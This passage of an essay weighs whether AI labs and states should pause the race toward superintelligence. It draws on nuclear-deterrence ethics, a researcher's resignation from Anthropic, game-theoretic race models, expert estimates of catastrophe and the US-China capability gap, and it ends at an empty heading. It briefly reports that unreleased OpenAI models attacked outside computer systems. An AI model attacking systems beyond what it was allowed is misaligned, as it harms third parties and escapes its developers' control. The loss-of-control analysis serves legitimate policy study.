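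In *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence*, Kavka argues that some widely accepted moral rules hold only because people assume certain extreme situations will never arise. He thinks any reasonable ethics must give heavy weight to results when an enormous amount is at stake. In the AI debate, advocates of racing and of restraint can both appeal to this principle, because each side believes it is preventing the greater disaster.

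### How far the nuclear arguments apply to AI

The ban on intending to kill innocent people hardly applies to an AI race. A nuclear deterrent works by threatening to kill, whereas an AI developer does not want its system to escape control and would be ruined if it did. In a later exchange about Bertrand Russell, Lackey maintained that a threat to commit murder does not become more acceptable because the person making it thinks it is unlikely to be carried out. The objection to an AI race, however, is to a risk, and it weakens as the risk shrinks. Someone who calls racing wrong must therefore say roughly how dangerous it is, which Finnis, Boyle and Grisez never had to do for deterrence. Their argument would apply directly only to a state that built AI to threaten foreign populations.

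Lackey's fifteen-to-one ratio does not apply to AI either. A one-sided nuclear attack would kill fewer people than a full war because only one side would fire. But a single AI system beyond human control could be as deadly as two. An argument for restraint based on its results therefore still depends on whether A's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

The complaint that nuclear deterrence imposed risks on outsiders applies well to an AI race. Defenders of deterrence could say it protected neutral countries too, by making war less likely. Advocates of racing can say something similar only if they believe their side's entry makes AI safer overall. But AI also offers outsiders benefits that nuclear weapons never did, such as new medicines. Those benefits might make some risk acceptable, though outsiders still would not have consented to it.

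McMahan's comparison between destruction and domination fits the AI debate closely, since extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. His argument that life under a rival is better than death is weaker for AI, because Soviet rule turned out to be temporary, while Amodei fears that AI could make repression permanent.

### Leaders as trustees

The main objection to all these arguments is that a leader acts on behalf of other people. A person may give up a career or even a life for a principle, but a president who lets a hostile state take over the country gives up the freedom of millions of people who never agreed to it. The New York Review's critic traces this idea from Luther to Max Weber, who held that a politician may have to sacrifice personal purity for the community. Nuclear states have acted on a similar view. *Moral and Political Necessities* notes that they have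 resisted demands to abolish their weapons partly for fear of the instability that might follow.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a limited version of the objection. He agrees that killing innocent people is wrong, but thinks a government may do it in a supreme emergency, when defeat would destroy a free civilisation. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities when a Nazi victory seemed possible. He says the airmen did what their role required and must still bear guilt for it. The New York Review's critic calls the idea that an act could be both wrong and necessary "intellectual suicide". Even on Walzer's view, a government would need to show that coming second in AI was an emergency of that kind, and that no lesser measure could prevent it.

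One reply is that trustees have no more right to harm outsiders than the people they represent do. A guardian must look after a child's interests but may not rob the neighbours to do so. If citizens have no right to expose the rest of the world to a grave risk for their own advantage, they cannot give their government that right. This reply is strongest when the government seeks wealth or prestige and weakest when it is defending the country against conquest, because people may impose some risks on others in self-defence.

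The people a leader represents would also die in a catastrophe, so a leader who stakes everything those people have on a dangerous race may be failing them, even with the best intentions. Citizens can decide for themselves how much risk to accept if their government tells them the truth and lets them vote. Their vote would answer the objection that restraint sacrifices them without their consent, though it could not give consent for people in other countries.

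Company executives have a weaker claim to be trustees. They owe duties to shareholders, who would lose money, but not their freedom, if the company stopped. Executives may say that their company is protecting humanity from a more reckless competitor, but humanity did not appoint them to do that.

### Whether a researcher should resign

An individual researcher can refuse to take part in the race without sacrificing their country's interests. Huamani (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and had done similar work at OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* says he found Anthropic's safety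 efforts sincere but had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he said people at Anthropic understood the dangers well but raced because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that should not start in a private company's chat channels. He also urged other researchers not to keep working without objecting and tell themselves it was happening anyway.

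Replaceability is an obvious objection. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. Anthropic can hire someone else, and if the new researcher is 95 per cent as productive, Coxon's departure removes only a twentieth of his contribution. The replacement may also worry less about safety, like the other candidate for George's job.

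But employers cannot always replace everyone who leaves. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause a bad result although no single act seems to matter. An employee may not know whether one more refusal would change the result. Suppose a project needs at least 50 of its 60 specialists and cannot hire more. It can lose ten people and continue, but an eleventh resignation would stop it. A specialist who sees a 5 per cent chance that exactly ten others will leave has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the project by leaving too.

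Coxon's resignation also had side effects of the kind Glover describes. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, whereas Williams thought George too obscure to influence anyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Public agreement from someone in that position is unusual, though it did not stop the company's work.

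Someone who thinks the work itself is wrong has reason to stop even if stopping has none of these effects. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez held that everyone involved in deterrence had to stop cooperating with it, but that each person's specific duty depended on their responsibilities. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project even though it could continue without him. In an AI company, the duty to leave would be clearest for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did. A safety researcher who believes the company will continue regardless has a harder choice, because a less able replacement could leave its models more dangerous.

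## How great the danger must be before stopping is the best reply

Both the moral case against racing and the self-interested one depend on how dangerous the race is. Several formal models give a level of danger above which stopping is a side's best reply, meaning the choice that serves it best given what its rival does. These thresholds differ widely, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what would change if only one side stopped.

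### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

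A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

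The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams raise the danger here. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a team that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay in front. But there are exceptions. For example, if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

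When all capabilities are known, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be and still win. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 could be beaten by a second team that chose a level just under 0.2. The second team would think the risk worthwhile because the leader's success is worth nothing to it. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the second team would have to drop all precautions to catch up, and would gain nothing by doing so. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and would be completely safe only if its lead were at least 1.

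Armstrong and colleagues did not consider enmity above 1 or disasters many times worse than losing. The teams in their model can choose how careful to be, but they cannot stop.

### One threshold if the rival pauses, another if it races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes the first of these limits and replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be any size. *W* is the winner's advantage, and when it is 1 the loser gets nothing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and a state that wins while pausing has none. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and their uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. When uncertainty is greater,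 being ahead or going faster affects who wins less.

If two equal states, A and B, both race with *W* at 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), A has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe victory, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If A pauses while B races, A's chance of a safe victory falls to about 18 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to about 12.3 per cent. Pausing therefore lowers A's chance of a safe victory by about 24 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by less than 3. It is worthwhile only if *C* is at least 8.9, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

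If B pauses, racing would raise A's chance of a safe victory from 50 to about 69 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12 per cent, so A does better to pause once *C* reaches 1.6.

These two thresholds separate three of the model's four "worlds". Below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is ahead. The table gives the lowest *C* at which each state should pause, with a lead of 0.2 for comparison. Racing is worth 0.15 on the same scale.

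| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | Pause at any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome called Subversion. Above 3.6, the follower also pauses because it knows the leader will pause regardless, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Between equal states, *C* must reach 8.9 before a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

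The leader's threshold is low because its choice matters more. If it pauses alone, it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to less than 6 per cent. If the follower pauses alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by less than half a percentage point, since the leader would probably have won anyway. The essay "Pause from Behind" gives the opposite advice, that the side with no hope of winning should stop first. Its argument depends on the leader pausing in return, which is impossible in a game where both sides choose once and at the same time.

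Pausing is easier to justify when uncertainty is greater or the winner's advantage is smaller. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

The second threshold exists only because a "paused" state can still win, since pausing in the model means developing at maximum safety and lower speed. If pausing meant giving up all chance of victory, a racing rival would win for certain and the danger would stay at 15 per cent, so no value of *C* would justify pausing alone. In the model, taking more risk also makes a state faster. Raising the danger of racing from 15 to 30 per cent therefore makes a joint pause more attractive, lowering the first threshold to 0.6, but makes a lone pause less attractive, raising the second to about 21.

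### When one racer does all the damage

In a model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, each country either develops artificial general intelligence at a baseline speed or accelerates by moving resources away from risk reduction. Coming first is worth *F* and coming second is worth *S*. A country at baseline speed beats one that accelerates with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

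The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if *F* is 100, *S* is 40 and *x* is 20 per cent, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

| Cost *c* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

When the cost *c* is 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. When *c* is 30, restraint is the better reply to restraint. But against a rival that accelerates, restraint is worse by 18 in both rows, and the gap stays at 18 however large *c* is. This is because the first country to accelerate imposes the full cost on both, and the second can't prevent any of it by holding back.

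Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In this example, stopping alone would become the best reply if the second country's acceleration added more than 18 to the cost. As with the simple break-even point for stopping alone, A needs to know how much danger its own entry adds, which it can't work out from the total danger.

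*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes, by different reasoning, that states competing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. An earlier model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes instead that the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety. A developer in that model can escape the danger by being careful, which nobody can do if a rival's AI might kill everyone.

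The RAND study also considers a longer race in which both countries collect returns, such as revenue, until artificial general intelligence arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one speed throughout and the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. With *c* at 10, mutual restraint is stable only if a restrained country earns at least 0.9 more per round than it would by accelerating alone, which is hard to achieve if faster development brings in more customers. With *c* at 30, mutual restraint is stable even if a restrained country earns up to 1.3 less per round.

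### A danger that depends on the leader

In the models so far, each side chooses a speed and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. As the AI gets further above the threshold, this risk usually grows and never falls.

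A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. Racing adds capability faster than pacing (keeping level with the safety threshold) by a rate of 1 − *g*. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the rate of disaster in a race that starts at the threshold.

- **Low hazard**, below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing together raises both firms' profits faster than the danger erodes them. Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not.
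- **Middle hazard**, between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*. Both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each outcome is stable once they are in it.
- **High hazard**, above (1 − *g*)*α*. Pacing is stable and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one-half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. If the rival is willing to pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

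Only the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, because a follower that slows down doesn't affect the most advanced AI. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower therefore races until it draws level, while the leader waits. But a leader whose AI is already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that a firm can protect itself by pausing without trusting its rival. Suppose the firms are level and A pauses. B can then wait for safety to catch up without falling behind A. A disaster would end B's profits too, so B has its own reason to be careful, which also protects A. Pausing therefore guarantees A a minimum profit. Each firm can rely on the other's minimum to raise its own at an earlier stage, and repeating the argument gives an upper limit on the chance of disaster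 by any date. The limit applies if safety advances at more than half the top speed and the firms discount future profits heavily enough. A firm may still earn more than its minimum by racing, so the argument doesn't show that pausing is its best reply.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm that stops cannot restart. Firms at high risk in the model want to stop if and only if their rival stops. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, expressed this preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed. In the model, both firms stop if each sees the other's decision immediately and knows the other is rational. The first firm can stop without a promise from its rival because it knows that the rival, with no competitor left to outrun,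 will then prefer to stop too. In a version where each firm also suspects that its rival will never stop, enough suspicion makes both race until disaster is certain.

Visible progress helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, and the team can't respond if the rival slows down. Firms that can respond have more to gain from openness, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time.

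### The leader or the follower

The four main models give different answers about restraint against a rival that keeps racing.

| Model | Is lone restraint a best reply? | For which side? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Partly, since a larger lead allows more safety | Leader |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes, if catastrophe is bad enough compared with defeat | Leader first, follower at a much higher cost |
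| Abraham and colleagues | No, at any level of danger | Neither |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, for a time, if the hazard is high | Leader |

When restraint is beneficial, the leader is the first to benefit, because in these models the danger comes from whoever builds the most advanced system. Applied to the present race, the models imply that the United States has a stronger reason than China to slow down alone, and that a company only slightly ahead of its competitors has very little reason to do so.

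These papers don't support a long halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows only until its rival draws level, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the state that pauses is still trying to win. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the best time for the leader to begin a lone pause is immediately if a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, but after about 15 months if it would last 36.

### How dangerous experts think AI is

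All of these models need an estimate of the danger, and expert estimates differ by a factor of thousands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety.

Surveys give less extreme figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the median was 10 per cent, but a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at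 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

More recent forecasts give separate estimates for slow and fast AI progress. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts this chance at 2 per cent by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. For the period to 2030, the estimates are 0.08 and 1 per cent respectively. These figures exclude any loss of control that does not kill people on that scale.

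Estimates of catastrophic risk can be higher because they count smaller harms as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the result is little evidence of how likely extinction is.

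Some prominent researchers gave more alarming estimates in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

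In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group shared Shendruk's doubts, saying that too little is known to estimate it. The figures are best read as a record of what informed people believe, which is still useful here because a side chooses its best reply according to what it believes.

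Even as beliefs, the forecasts are not quite what the models need. Some of the forecasters who gave low figures in 2026 expected early disasters to bring protective rules before anything worse happened. A low estimate that assumes people will slow down is not evidence that a race is safe. The surveys also do not measure how much the danger would fall if one side stopped. The closest figures are the estimates of 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress. It would be very generous to assume that A could cut the danger from 10 to 2 per cent by stopping alone. Even then, if A has an even chance of winning the race, it should stop only if it thinks a safe victory by B is worth at least 85 per cent as much as its own.

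### How much of the disagreement comes from the danger

People who see almost no danger have no reason to slow down, which explains part of the dispute. Trump called the warnings a hoax, and anyone who believes that can decide against slowing down without a model. Among researchers, those who are more concerned also seem more likely to support restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

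Among people who take the danger seriously, the size of their estimates explains much less about what they choose to do. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and he runs a leading AI company. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has put it at 20 per cent, signed a call in 2023 for a six-month pause. Elon Musk, whose estimate is 10 to 30 per cent, signed the same call and is now building advanced AI himself. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he takes part because advanced AI would be built even without him. Hubinger and Coxon both thought Anthropic's work might kill everyone, but only Coxon left the company.

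The models show how people can agree on the danger and still disagree about racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if two equal states both accept the 15 per cent figure, one that considers extinction 100 times as bad as defeat should pause alone, while one that considers it 5 times as bad should pause only if its rival does. In the RAND model, even a state that considers extinction infinitely worse than defeat has no reason to pause alone, unless a second racer adds to the danger.

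Even worried experts' estimates of the danger may be too low to make a firm slow down if it counts only its profits. A 10 per cent chance of disaster within a decade is about 1 per cent a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a constant hazard, a leader slows down alone only if the hazard exceeds the extra profit growth it gets from racing. If racing adds 20 percentage points a year to its growth, the hazard would have to exceed 20 per cent a year, which amounts to an 86 per cent chance of disaster within a decade.

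Firms may race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes this worse, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Convincing such firms that AI is more dangerous than they thought might not be enough to make any of them stop alone.

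## Whether a rival would overtake a side that stopped

Advocates of racing assume that a side that stops will lose its lead. Whether the United States would lose its lead depends on how far ahead it is and how fast China could advance without a front-runner to follow.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

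Other tests produce somewhat different estimates. In July 2026, NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. He thinks Chinese developers train their models to suit the published questions, possibly without meaning to.

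Epoch AI also dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months.

Another estimate of the lead starts from computing power, or compute, the main input to AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that the United States had about 10 times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. The United States produces 50 to 100 times as much compute as China, but China narrows the gap by buying, smuggling and renting American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases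 full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers there.

IFP later estimated the compute advantage at about 16 times. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should give a lead of about 13 months, but the lead Epoch AI observes is only about half as long.

### What the follower gets from the leader

Chinese companies make up much of the difference by learning from American ones. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind and can keep pace with less effort.

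One way for a trailing developer to benefit from the leader's progress is distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report in which Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges of this kind between its models and three Chinese companies. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

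Distillation saves the follower a great deal of compute. American companies now use more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from what works. A follower can instead train its own model on the leading model's finished solutions. For example, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

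Followers also benefit because expensive new training data often costs far less a few months later, and because they can copy methods that others have already proved. Spies might also steal a whole model, and IFP says that American companies cannot currently stop well-resourced, state-backed thieves.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that these channels narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. New methods spread in both directions, since American companies also read Chinese research and study open Chinese models. Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI guesses that copying lets a company match a rival with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Small models learn less from distillation, so a shortage of chips also limits what a follower can gain from it. DeepSeek's R1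 model scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest. Of the models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead. This conclusion builds on IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that the American advantage in compute should provide. ChinaTalk thinks other ways of following recover a little more.

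The evidence for these figures is thin. IFP had few experiments to calibrate its estimate against, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the distillation that Anthropic reported "very mixed". Chinese companies may instead owe their progress to making better use of their chips. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that this explains much of it, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. If it did, stopping would be riskier for the United States, because China's own methods would keep working after American progress stopped.

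In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They separate capabilities that China develops itself from those it derives from the United States. If American development halted, China would have no new American models to distil, but the halt would not by itself stop China from smuggling chips.

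### Limits on compute and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. The first is to limit what companies can use to develop new models, such as compute or AI that does AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

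IFP's figures imply that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of 13 months, or roughly 3.25 months for each of the four doublings. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would eventually lose about 3.25 months of lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is about the whole of the present lead if China still gained as much from distillation. America would therefore probably stay ahead under a moderate limit, but a severe one could let China catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that ordinary safety rules would have a much smaller effect on the race, perhaps 1 to 2 per cent.

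The second way is for companies to keep developing at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose China gains about six months by learning from released American models. If American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to learn from models that are about six months older. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen. The gap could appear to shrink, because the best American models would not be public.

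Delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities, so it is not restraint in the sense used here. It gives society more time to prepare for misuse but does little about loss of control inside a company. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked outside computer systems in July 2026 had not been released. A delay helps only until others release something similar. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, by the end of 2026.

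### When the leader stops completely

Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why a leader that stops can stay ahead longer than its lead suggests. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, and diffusion slows as the gap closes because less is left to copy.

Suppose the leader stops when it is 30 points ahead. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and another 4 from diffusion, which closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If it kept up its initial speed of 5 points a month, it would draw level in six months. But by the time the gap is 15 points, diffusion adds only 2 points a month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. If *a* is the monthly gain from its own research, *G* the gap and *δ* (delta) the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the time it needs is

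(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

which here is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

In the full model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, a follower that is six months behind and owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to diffusion again needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81 per cent from them, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a prediction of the model. IFP's estimate of the lead that distillation recovers does not confirm the 81 per cent, because it measures something different.

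A follower that relies less on the leader catches up sooner, even if it starts from the same distance and at the same speed.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |

If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In the main example, the follower's own research moves at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader can therefore keep its lead indefinitely while using about 0.9 per cent of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it uses 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader close to the limit has almost no time to react if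 it has misjudged the follower's speed.

### What a pause does to the risk

The model also gives the chance of a catastrophe during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if there is no rival. These inputs also come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the results apply to that scenario and are not estimates of the real danger.

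If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries pause for 12 months. The lone pause does almost as well because the leader learns as much about safety as it would in a joint pause and still finishes first. The follower catches up by the end of the pause but then has nothing left to copy, and the leader pulls ahead again.

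These figures are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the takeoff period, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's project. Gan calls this first-arrival closure. Under the alternative, independent closure, the second country continues until it finishes too.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries finish |
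|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

Most of the benefit of a lone pause therefore depends on the assumption that the winner can and will end the danger from its rival. Someone who rejects that assumption should not be much reassured by the 29 per cent figure. Sharing safety research would help, because the 94 per cent figure falls to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. The third row shows that delay achieves much less alone than when combined with safety research.

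Of the model's results, those in the last two rows count most against domestic speed limits. The risk ceiling would lower the danger from 75 to 65 per cent if there were no rival, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68 per cent. But when a rival is racing, both policies make the world more dangerous than an open race does. They slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous stage with less knowledge of safety. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Fixing the shares of compute from the start avoids this problem by spreading out the delay.

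### What could change the answer

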